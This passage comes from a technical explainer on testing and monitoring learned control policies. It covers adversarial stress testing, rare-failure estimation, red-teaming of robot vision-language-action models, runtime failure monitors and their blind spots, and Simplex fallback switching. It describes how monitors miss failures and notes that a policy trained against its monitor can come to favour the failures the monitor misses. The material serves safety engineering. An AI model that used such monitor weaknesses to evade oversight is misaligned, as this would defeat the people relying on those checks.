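and the score for the run is the lowest value it reaches. At 700 feet horizontally and 40 vertically, the two numbers are 200 and −60, so the robustness is 200. At 450 and 80 they are −50 and −20, so the robustness is −20 and the run has violated the rule.

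A typical search then goes as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of disturbance sequences and score each run.
2. Keep the sequences with the lowest scores.
3. Make new sequences by altering and combining them.
4. Repeat until a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

In the small plant this leads directly to a failure, because every push upwards lowers the score. In a more complicated system, the search can get stuck at a near miss where no small change lowers the score further. Some methods therefore occasionally accept a sequence with a higher score to escape. Others fit a statistical model to the scores so far and run the next test where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. This reduces the number of runs needed, which helps when each run takes a lot of time or computing power.

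The score also depends on units. Corso and colleagues point out that if a specification combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with an angle in radians, the engine speed will dominate the score because its values are much larger.

### Adaptive stress testing

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰. Adaptive stress testing avoids searching over whole sequences. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a program that looks at the current state and chooses the next disturbance. The adversary receives these rewards:

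- at each step before a failure, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end of a run without a failure, a large penalty −λ
- on reaching a failure, 0.

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a failing run's total reward is the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence. An adversary that maximises its reward therefore finds the most likely failure. In the small plant, the single shove earns −18 and the three smaller pushes earn −8.4, leaving out a constant shared by all three-step runs. A run without disturbances earns −λ, so the tester has to set λ above 8.4. Otherwise, the adversary would do best by leaving the machine alone.

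An early use of this method was to test a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to an overview by the Stanford AI Lab, the testers could not see the simulator's internal state and controlled the disturbances only through the seed of its random number generator. A company can therefore have its system tested this way without revealing how it works. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same method for use at sea.

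### Estimating a one-in-a-million probability

Finding a failure doesn't tell the tester how often it will happen. Suppose the disturbance is a single number d with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails when d exceeds 4.75. The true probability P is 1.02 in a million. With N plain random runs, the standard error as a share of P is about

1/√(N × P).

For this to be 10%, N has to be 100/P, or about 98 million runs.

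Importance sampling draws d from another distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each run. The estimate is

(1/N) × the sum, over the failing runs, of p(d)/q(d).

If q is a normal distribution centred on 4.75 with the same spread, about half of the runs fail. The weight is exp(11.28 − 4.75d), so a failing run with d = 5 counts as 3.8 millionths of a failure. The average squared contribution per run is 6.6 × 10⁻¹², which is 6.4 times P². Subtracting P² gives a variance of 5.4P² per run, so reaching a 10% standard error takes 5.4/0.1², or about 540 runs.

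The choice of q matters a great deal:

| Centre of the sampling distribution | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 98 million |
| 3 | 3,500 |
| 4.75 | 540 |
| 8 | 94,000 |
| 12 | over 90 trillion |

Centring the samples on 12 makes nearly every run fail, but almost none of the samples fall just above 4.75, where real failures are most common.

In practice, the tester doesn't know where the failures are, so the cross-entropy method moves the sampling distribution q towards them in stages. At each stage, it runs a batch drawn from the current q, selects the 10% of runs that came closest to failing, and fits a new q to them, weighting each run to correct for having been drawn from the old q. In the example, with large batches, the centre of q would move from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9.

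Multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. About one run in ten has d above 1.28, one in ten of those has d above 2.33, and so on through 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. At each stage, the method makes new runs by slightly varying those that passed the last threshold. Each one-in-ten probability is easy to measure, and multiplying all six gives the rare event's probability of about one in a million.

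Real runs have many disturbances, and a run's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so small mismatches between p and q multiply. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) addresses this by learning the few combinations of disturbances that matter most, and tests the method on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

### How a second kind of failure goes unnoticed

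Suppose the same system also fails when d is below −4, which happens about 32 times in a million, so the true probability of failure is about 33 in a million. A tester who has found only the failures above 4.75 and samples around that value will draw a number below −4 about once in 10¹⁸ runs. After 540 runs, the estimate will still be about one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. That is too low by a factor of 32, and nothing in the results would reveal the error. 100,000 plain runs would probably have done better, since on average they would include three of the missed failures.

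Importance sampling is still correct on average, but only because extremely rare results get enormous weights. If one of the 540 runs did fall at −4, its weight would be 14 trillion, and the estimated probability of failure would be 26 billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for rare failures of language models, where weights become huge and estimates collapse if the sampling distribution rarely produces some of the failures.

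Corso and colleagues recommend checking for large weights, but this helps only if the sampler draws a run that has one. Drawing half of the runs around 4.75 and half around −4 would solve the problem, and about 940 runs would then give a 10% standard error, but the tester has to know about the second region first. Using plain random runs for a tenth of the total limits the weights to 10, but 54 plain runs would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs 32 times in a million runs.

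### An adversary in the car ahead

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested two neural network policies that make a car follow the one in front at a distance of two seconds. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had completed ten hours of simulated driving without a collision, with the car in front performing manoeuvres designed by people. The imitation policy looked safer because it had never come closer than 23.8 metres to the car in front, while the reinforcement learning policy had come within 7.8 metres.

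The researchers then trained an adversary to drive the car in front, with a reward that rose as the gap shrank. They trained it five times against each policy in each of four speed ranges. Each run had 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes, for a total of 100,000 episodes. The imitation policy crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning policy 16 times, which reversed the earlier verdict. The adversary had exposed a fault in the imitation policy, which kept accelerating to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking.

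These counts don't measure how often the policies would crash on a real road, because the adversary repeats whatever causes collisions. In each training run, it tended to settle on a single way of causing them, which differed between runs. A tester who trained it only once might therefore have missed the others.

### Searches on robot policies

Recent searches for failures alter the scene in front of a robot. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one hazardous or fragile object to simulated household tasks. They recorded where the robot's hand moved in normal runs and placed the object there. If nothing unsafe happened, they moved it about a centimetre towards the hand's path and tried again, up to ten times. Six vision-language-action models behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes, for example by grasping a knife or knocking something over. On real robot arms, policies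 that normally succeeded over 90% of the time behaved unsafely in over 80% of trials.

The models that were better at the ordinary tasks were unsafe more often in the altered episodes. OpenVLA, an open-source model, succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary episodes and was unsafe in 64.9% of altered ones. An improved version succeeded in 97.1% and was unsafe in 90.5%. Part of the reason may be that a capable robot reliably reaches the place where the researchers put the hazard.

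In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched instead for object shapes that make a policy fail. Their program bends a digital model of an object at a few points, simulates the policy on the result, and keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates. The researchers printed two of the shapes it found for a plug-insertion task. On a real arm, success fell from 90% with the normal plug to 22.5% and 55% with these shapes, in 40 trials per shape. In simulated grasping, the full method cut success by 76% on average, but random bending cut it by about 63%, so a tester could have exposed much of these policies' fragility without a guided search.

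A search can also waste its limited test runs on one fault. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use many low-effort runs, for instance in a simulator, to choose a few high-effort ones. Their method corrects the low-effort results using the high-effort runs made so far, and favours scenes unlike those already tested. In a test of a vision system for cars, 24% of the scenes it chose produced failures. Without the parts that favour varied scenes, the share rose to 32%, but a measure of how widely the failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48. On a four-legged robot, about a fifth of the method's 30 tests produced severe failures, compared with almost none for an earlier method, although the researchers repeated this comparison only twice.

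Parashar and colleagues also found failures that did not occur in the simulator that was easier to run. In some scenes, a robot grasped a can in that simulator but failed in another that differed only in appearance. Retesting only the failures from the first simulator would have missed these cases.

### What a search without failures shows

The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failure. The rule of three doesn't answer this, because it requires runs drawn at random from the conditions of use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the possible failures. The backward search on the ACAS Xu networks could end in a proof only because it worked through every case on its grid.

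The result also depends on how long the search runs. In one of the speed ranges used by Kuutti and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning policy's first collision came after an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 episodes. If they had stopped at 2,400, they would probably have reported no collisions in that range.

If a search finds no failures, testers can make that result more informative by running the same search on a policy with a known fault. When the car in front could not exceed 30 metres per second, the reinforcement-learning policy had no collisions in 25,000 episodes. Adversaries trained under the same limits caused thousands of collisions with the imitation policy, so the search can find faults like the imitation policy's. The lack of collisions is therefore good evidence that the reinforcement-learning policy doesn't have that kind of fault, but weak evidence against faults that this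 adversary would have trouble finding.

Testers can also measure how much of the state space they have covered. One measure described by Corso and colleagues lays a grid over the states and uses the distance from each grid point to the nearest tested state, capped at one grid spacing. For the two-ReLU system, a grid of whole numbers from −6 to 6 has 13 points. The tester who stayed between −2 and 2 covered five of them, so coverage is only 38% even though every run passed. For a robot in a kitchen, the tester would first need a way to describe scenes so that those with similar descriptions lead to similar behaviour. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having such a description.

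### Which failures should count

An adversary with enough freedom can make any car crash, for example by ramming it from behind. Kuutti and colleagues criticise earlier work for allowing such crashes, including an adaptive stress testing study in which the simulated pedestrians were at fault in most of the collisions. In their own tests, they limited the braking and acceleration of the car in front and did not alter the policy's sensor readings. *Dynasto* (2026) argues that driving tests should produce failures that are plausible and varied as well as numerous.

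How plausible a failure has to be depends on what the tester wants to learn from it. A developer looking for faults can learn from a very unlikely run, since accelerating towards a braking car is a mistake even if it rarely leads to a crash. But a tester learns little about a policy from a failure that no policy could have avoided. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked that the task was still possible after they first placed the hazard. They assumed it stayed possible when they moved the object, and in one group of scenes all six models failed at the task every time.

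To estimate risk, testers need the probability of each failure, which they calculate from a model of the disturbances that may be wrong. In the worked example, if the standard deviation of d is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability that d exceeds 4.75 rises from 1.0 to 7.9 in a million. Testers can detect this error only by measuring real disturbances, and extreme disturbances are the hardest to collect data on.

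### Does fixing the failures improve the policy?

Goel and colleagues retrained the plug-insertion policy separately for each of the two difficult shapes, using that shape and the normal plug. On the real arm, success rose from 22.5% to 90% with the first shape and from 55% to 82.5% with the second. They report no loss on the normal plug, but in simulation the policy retrained on the first shape succeeded less often with the normal plug, down from 96% to 87.5%. The experiment doesn't show how the retrained policies would do with a third difficult shape.

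He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, compared retraining on risky scenes with retraining on randomly chosen ones. They also tried a combination that keeps the original policy and uses the one retrained on risky scenes only when a predictor rates the starting scene as risky. These are the failure rates:

| Task | Original policy | Retrained on random scenes | Retrained on risky scenes | Combination |
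|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 1.87% | 1.82% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin (simulated) | 14.40% | 20.70% | 16.30% | 13.30% |
| Moving a banana (real arm) | 11.15% | 18.05% | 6.05% | 3.72% |

In both simulated benchmarks, the policy retrained on risky scenes failed more often overall than the original. On RoboTwin, retraining on random scenes increased failures even more, so the cause there was probably further training in general rather than the focus on failures. The combination did best on all three tasks, but on RoboTwin it introduced eight new failures in 1,000 episodes while fixing 19.

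The results on the real arm are uncertain because He and colleagues used importance sampling with uneven weights, so the 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 unweighted ones.

Policies can also improve on average without improving in their worst cases. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) scored the runs of a video-game driver and a small wheeled robot against six temporal-logic rules, then changed the rewards and retrained. Compliance rose by 43.8% on average and total robustness improved for every rule, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of the six.

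After each repair, the developer has to repeat the search as well as the ordinary tests. The old failures are still useful starting points for the new search. Zhang and colleagues found that scenes tuned against one model often made other models behave unsafely too, and that tuning those scenes further on the new model usually made them more effective.

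## How can a monitor tell that a policy is failing?

Even a thorough search before deployment misses some failures. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) therefore pairs such a search with a runtime monitor that predicts safety violations from the policy's estimates of future reward.

A monitor computes a score from the run so far and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate monitors on recorded runs. If the alarm sounds at any point, a failing run counts as detected and a successful run counts as a false alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed failures. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 1 is perfect and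 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Monitors differ mainly in what they check:

| What the monitor checks | Sign of trouble | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machine is heading | The predicted path breaks the specification | A sudden change, such as a slipping grasp |
| The policy's inputs | They differ from those in successful runs | A mistake in a familiar scene |
| The policy's outputs | They are scattered, or change from one plan to the next | A confident mistake |
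| Progress on the task | The robot falls behind schedule | Damage done while finishing on time |

### Predicting where the machine is heading

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, present a monitor that needs no knowledge of the policy or the plant. It approximates the recent motion by a polynomial in time and extends it into the future. If x₀ is the latest reading and x₋₁ and x₋₂ are the two before it, the version of degree 2 predicts the reading m steps ahead as

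x₀ + m(x₀ − x₋₁) + (m²/2)(x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂).

The second term projects the current speed forward, and the third projects the current change in speed. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from the edge of a track, and its last three distances were 2.0, 1.7 and 1.5 metres. The first two terms predict a distance of 1.5 − 0.2m metres after m steps, which falls below 0.5 at the sixth step. The third term adds 0.05m², and the predicted distance then never falls below 1.3 metres, because the car is already turning away from the edge.

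Time-to-collision, a common measure in driving, uses only the first two terms. Henzinger and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated model racing car with two kinds of hand-written controller. The percentages refer to time steps rather than whole runs:

| Controller | Look-ahead | Polynomial: violations predicted | Polynomial: false alarms | Time-to-collision: violations predicted | Time-to-collision: false alarms |
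|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a planned path | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 1.4% | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Follows a planned path | 1 s | 99.1% | 9.9% | 87.0% | 23.6% |
| Steers towards gaps | 0.5 s | 99.3% | 5.4% | 80.8% | 1.8% |
| Steers towards gaps | 1 s | 99.7% | 26.2% | 91.1% | 19.8% |

Predicting twice as far ahead gives more time to react, but multiplied the polynomial method's false alarms by five to seven. Henzinger and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error that grows with a power of the look-ahead time and is larger for jerky motion. This is consistent with the worse results for the controller that steers towards gaps, which follows a less smooth path.

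A correct prediction can still come too late. In the two-ReLU system with a crash at x = 10, a monitor that predicted ten steps ahead without any error would first warn when x was about 5.81, past the point of no return at 5. To warn in time, it would have to predict when x will cross 5, and finding that limit requires knowledge of the plant. The method also needs a specification written in terms of measured quantities. Distance to a track edge is easy to measure, but no comparable number describes how badly a robot is folding a towel.

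### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain actions

Many robot policies trained by imitation, such as π0.5, start each plan for the next few movements from random noise, so the same camera image can lead to different plans. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that uses this randomness together with a check on the inputs.

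The input check uses two additional networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs, using only inputs from successful runs. The score is the difference between their outputs, which tends to be larger on inputs unlike those in the training data. Both networks receive the policy's encoding of the camera image instead of the pixels, which makes the score less sensitive to changes that the policy ignores.

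For the output check, FIPER samples a batch of plans and measures their entropy, which is higher when the plans are spread more evenly over a set of bins. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so half of the plans steer left at −1 and half steer right at +1. The variance is 1, although all the plans are good. If the plans are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance is only 1/3, although many of them now lead into the obstacle. With ten bins, the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, so the worse batch gets the higher score.

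FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high. On five tasks, two of them with real robots, it detected about 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length. It raised false alarms in about 35% of successful runs.

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia describes, checks instead whether the policy keeps to its plans. A policy might plan 16 movements, carry out the first eight and then plan again, so two successive plans overlap for eight movements. If the old plan passed an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may drive into it. Since single plans vary by chance, Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time, measures the statistical distance between successive batches over the overlap, and adds up these distances during the run. A high total indicates erratic behaviour.

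### Checking progress

A policy can also fail while its actions stay consistent, for example by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's consistency check caught only 44% of failures in tests where most were of this kind. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images or video). The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and must reason about the robot's progress before answering "ok" or "failure". An alarm from either part stops the robot. Together, the two parts detected 93% of failures in the same tests, while false alarms rose by 7%.

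| Test | Measure | Consistency check | Vision-language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | Failures detected | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| | False alarms | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | Failures detected | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| | False alarms | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| | Average time of alarm | 9.8 s | 12.9 s | 9.6 s |

The chair test had only ten failing and ten successful runs. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer a query, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but far too slow for one about to collide. It also needed the video, because with a single image it reported a failure in every run of the box test, including the successful ones. Agia says Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

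*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress from the activations of the policy itself, the vision-language-action model π0.5. It trains a linear probe on successful demonstrations to predict what share of the run remains at each moment. During operation, the score is the probe's estimate minus the share that should remain at that point in a successful run of average length. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half should remain at step 100, so an estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3, which means that the robot is behind schedule.

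They compared the probe with two monitors that had also learned from failing runs. SAFE is a small network trained on the policy's activations to predict failure. Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion weights that judges robot progress from video. With thresholds that gave 5% false alarms, the monitors had detected these shares of failures at successive points in simulated runs:

| Monitor | 25% of run elapsed | 50% | 75% | End |
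|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, further trained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

All three monitors missed more than a quarter of the failures, and most of the alarms came in the second half of the run. The probe's advantage is that it takes about 0.03 milliseconds per reading, compared with half a second for Robometer.

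### Setting the threshold

Developers commonly set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without any assumption about how the monitor works. Suppose they record n successful runs and note the highest score in each. Another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the highest scores are ranked together. If the threshold is the k-th smallest recorded score, the new run sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the n + 1 − k places above it. Leaving ties aside, the probability of a false alarm is therefore

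(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

To keep this probability at or below 5%, k must be at least 0.95(n + 1). With 50 runs that is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score and the probability is 2/51, or 3.9%. With 19 runs, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. With 18 runs, k would have to be at least 18.05, but there are only 18 scores, so only a monitor that never raises an alarm can guarantee at most 5%. The chair test used ten calibration runs, so even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a probability of at most 1/11, or 9.1%.

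The 3.9% figure is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the developers might have recorded. A particular set may contain unusually low scores and give a threshold that is too low. The actual false alarm rate is above 5% for about 28% of all possible sets, and above 10% for about 3%.

When two monitors are combined, the limit on false alarms depends on how their alarms are counted. If each monitor has a 5% limit and an alarm from either counts, as in Sentinel and *VLA-FAIL* (2026), the combined limit rises to 10%. If both must raise an alarm, as in FIPER, the limit stays at 5%.

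The guarantee also requires exchangeability, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out. The new run must come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so that its place in the ranking is a matter of chance. Different lighting, a new task or an updated policy can break this condition. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on one set of simulated runs and then measured the rate on another. A simple monitor that counted the steps since the robot arm last moved noticeably had false-alarm rates of 7.3% and 7.0% with two different policies. A monitor modelled on SAFE reached 26.5% on tasks absent from its training data.

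This guarantee does not limit missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. A monitor that gave every run a random score would also satisfy it, but would detect only 3.9% of failures, the same percentage as its false alarms in successful runs. Developers could calibrate on failing runs instead, and 19 would be enough to limit missed failures to 5%. But that limit would hold only if later failures were of the same kinds, in the same proportions, and the resulting threshold might flag most successful runs too.

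### When failures are rare

Even a small false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failing runs | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 successful runs | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. If the policy failed in 10% of runs, the same monitor would give 900 real alarms and 450 false ones, so 67% would be real. If it failed in 0.1% of runs, under 2% would be real. As a policy improves, a smaller share of an unchanged monitor's alarms are therefore real, and an operator who has just checked 20 false alarms may ignore the next one.

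Published tests rarely show this effect because failures are far more common in them than in normal operation. Bhardwaj and colleagues used equal numbers of failing and successful runs. With that mix, 95% of the example monitor's alarms would be real.

If 100 of 10,000 runs fail and a monitor detects 90 of those failures, half of its alarms will be real if it raises 90 false alarms in the 9,900 successful runs, or one in 110. Guaranteeing that rate by conformal calibration takes at least 109 successful runs. Raising the alarm threshold to reach it would probably also reduce the share of failures detected. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive each one is, which depends on what the robot does after an alarm.

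### Failure signals or a clock?

In most tests, successful runs stop when the task is done, while failing runs continue until a time limit. A monitor can then score well simply because failing runs last longer. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a clock that only counts steps. They calibrated it the same way as FIPER and compared the two on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The clock equalled or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On one of them, pushing a T-shaped block into place, it scored 0.97 against FIPER's 0.71.

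When Li and colleagues used a measure that gives more credit to early alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. FIPER therefore provides information that a clock lacks, but less than its overall balanced accuracy suggests. Among runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum time, its balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 (chance is 0.5) on the four tasks with enough runs to measure it.

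The same problem affects other monitors. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the AUROC of the monitor based on arm movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they scored only the early part of each run. The progress probe's score also partly reflects elapsed time. Once a run exceeds the average length, the share that should remain in the probe's formula becomes negative and keeps falling, so the score rises with time even if the probe's estimate stays the same.

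A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual probably needs attention. But a simple timer can give that warning. A more elaborate monitor is worth having only if it warns earlier than a timer or catches failures in runs that finish in the usual time.

Monitors can also score worse on real robots than in simulation because operators stop failing runs early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 on one set of simulated tasks and 0.84 on a physical robot, where very few runs were available. In simulated failures of one policy, about 65% of the camera frames came after the failure had begun. On the real robot, the share was only 9% to 14%, because the operator stopped a failing run after about two seconds. The simulated score is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor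 works in the first two seconds of a failure, when a warning would be most useful.

### When the policy or the task changes

Developers usually train a monitor once and leave it unchanged while the robot moves to new tasks and receives new policy weights. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured the effect on 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. To keep run length from inflating the results, they scored each run only up to the length of the shortest run of the same task. An unchanged monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained for and 0.54 after both the task and the policy version changed.

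Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because the monitor no longer ranks failing runs above successful ones. Jadhav and colleagues retrain the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded or failed. After each successful run, they also raise the threshold if there was a false alarm and lower it slightly if there wasn't, which keeps the long-run false alarm rate near the target.

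On the real arms, retraining clearly improved the AUROC after a switch, to 0.66, but a failing run still scored below a successful one about a third of the time. The method also has to learn from failures that occur in use, so it helps least with the first failures after a change.

### Familiar failures and harmless surprises

One objection to checking a policy's inputs is that an unfamiliar scene often does no harm. In Agia's simulated tests with altered boxes, monitors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in every successful run. FIPER's answer is to require uncertain actions as well. Römer and colleagues tested how much this helps by also running a version in which either sign was enough:

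| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either sign | Varies during the run | 100% | 95% |
| Both signs | Varies during the run | 91% | 35% |

Requiring both signs removed most of the false alarms, but with a constant threshold the monitor also missed 41% of failures. The varying threshold detected far more failures, but Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not cover it. Even with the constant threshold, the false alarm rate exceeded its targets of 1% to 10%, probably because many of the successful test runs took place in altered scenes.

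The opposite problem is harder to solve. In the two-ReLU system, the starts at 4.9 and 5.1 are on either side of the limit but are almost the same input, and the policy consistently gives its strongest push from both. Neither kind of check would find anything wrong at the start. A progress monitor would eventually detect that the run from 5.1 is moving away from zero, but too late.

Something similar can happen on real robots. The progress probe had an AUROC of 0.26 when a robot arm poured coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance even when the arm moves normally, and that a spill changes only a small part of the image. However, a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same pouring runs. With 20 runs per task, neither figure is very reliable.

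### One black box checking another

A more fundamental objection is that many monitors are neural networks too. If nobody can analyse the policy, it is not obvious why anyone should trust a vision-language model to judge it.

A monitor can be easier to analyse than the policy because it can be much simpler. The polynomial method fits on one line, and the progress probe has about 2,000 weights, compared with 3 billion in π0.5. Simplicity helps less with the probe, because its inputs are activations that nobody fully understands, while the polynomial method's inputs are positions and speeds. The researchers observed the link between those activations and the robot's progress in recorded runs, and an update to the policy could change that link even if the probe stays the same.

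Conformal calibration works whatever is inside the monitor, but its guarantee covers only false alarms and holds only while conditions stay the same. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, warns that the guarantee can also fail when developers train a policy against its own monitor. Training then favours whatever the monitor accepts, including failures it misses, so later runs no longer resemble the calibration runs.

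A monitor can also miss failures if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. A monitor that reads the policy's activations is fast and needs little computation, but if the policy mistakes a can of soup for salad dressing, its activations may well look like those of a successful run. Wan and colleagues find a general trade-off of this kind, in which the judgments that come earliest and need the least computation are the least informative about whether the task succeeded. A separate vision-language model is less likely to share the policy's mistakes, but it is slower, and if it uses the same camera, it also misses anything hidden from that camera.

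The case for an opaque monitor depends on testing it. Sentinel detected all ten failures in the chair test, but by the calculation used earlier for clean records, it could still miss as many as 26% of failures in the long run. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to detect every one of about 300 failures. A policy that fails in 1% of runs would need about 30,000 runs to produce that many. Testers can collect failures faster by searching for them, but the measured detection rate then applies only to the kinds of failure that the search finds.

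## What should happen when the monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm prevents a failure only if something acts on it in time. The machine can stop, or a person or a simpler controller can take over. Switching to a simpler controller is the most developed of these options, and under the right conditions it allows a safety proof that covers every run, however large the network.

Falling back on a verified program when a check fails is an older idea than today's learned policies. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two sorting programs, a fast one too complex to verify and a slow one proved correct. The computer runs the fast program first, but lets it only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete any. It then checks that the list is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails or the fast program takes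 too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct whatever the fast program does.

A machine often cannot check whether a command is correct, but Sha points out that it can check whether it could still recover after carrying the command out. The Simplex architecture uses this check to decide when a trusted switch should hand control from an unverified controller, such as a learned policy, to a simple, verified fallback. The switch acts before the machine leaves the states from which the fallback can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

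In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call any method runtime assurance if it lets a trusted mechanism alter unsafe commands during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents Simplex as a way to limit what a learned controller may do while realistic systems still cannot be completely verified.

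### A proof that never looks at the network

Take the plant x' = 1.2x + u again, with a motor that keeps u between −1 and 1 whatever command it receives. The strongest push can bring the machine back from any |x| below 5, but not from 5 or beyond. The switch follows this rule:

- If |x| is below 10/3, the learned policy chooses the push.
- If |x| is 10/3 or more, the fallback takes over with u = −0.5x, limited to between −1 and 1.

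Suppose the machine starts with |x| below 5. While the policy is in control, the worst it can do is push outwards with full force, so

|x'| ≤ 1.2|x| + 1 < 1.2 × 10/3 + 1 = 5.

The fallback gives the same push as the two-ReLU policy, which, as shown earlier, brings the machine closer to zero from anywhere below 5. In both cases the next state is still below 5, and the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the machine never reaches 5.

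The proof holds for the two-ReLU network, for a network with 3 billion weights and for a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the policy. For example, the version of the two-ReLU network with the weight of 0.9 fails from −4 on its own, but with the switch in place, the fallback takes over at −4 and brings the machine back.

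The proof does not show that the machine does its job. A policy that always pushed +1 would take x from 0 to 3.64 in three steps. The fallback would bring it down to 3.04, the next push would take it to 4.65, and the fallback would then need nine steps to get it below 10/3 again. The machine would stay safe but do no useful work. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly notes that most such methods for cars guard against collisions and other local dangers rather than against failing to complete the trip.

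The failure detectors described in the previous section could also trigger the fallback, but they can miss failures, so the proof would no longer hold. The proof requires a switch that compares the state with a limit calculated from the plant and the fallback.

### Disturbances, wrong models and wrong readings

The proof assumes that the equation is exact and that the switch knows x exactly. Suppose instead that a disturbance of up to D, in either direction, acts at every step. The fallback can then save the machine only from below 5 − 5D. The policy's worst push and the worst disturbance together must not take the machine past that point, so the switching point s has to satisfy

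1.2s + 1 + D = 5 − 5D,

which gives s = 10/3 − 5D.

| Largest disturbance D | Point of no return | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 2.83 |
| 0.3 | 3.50 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.83 |

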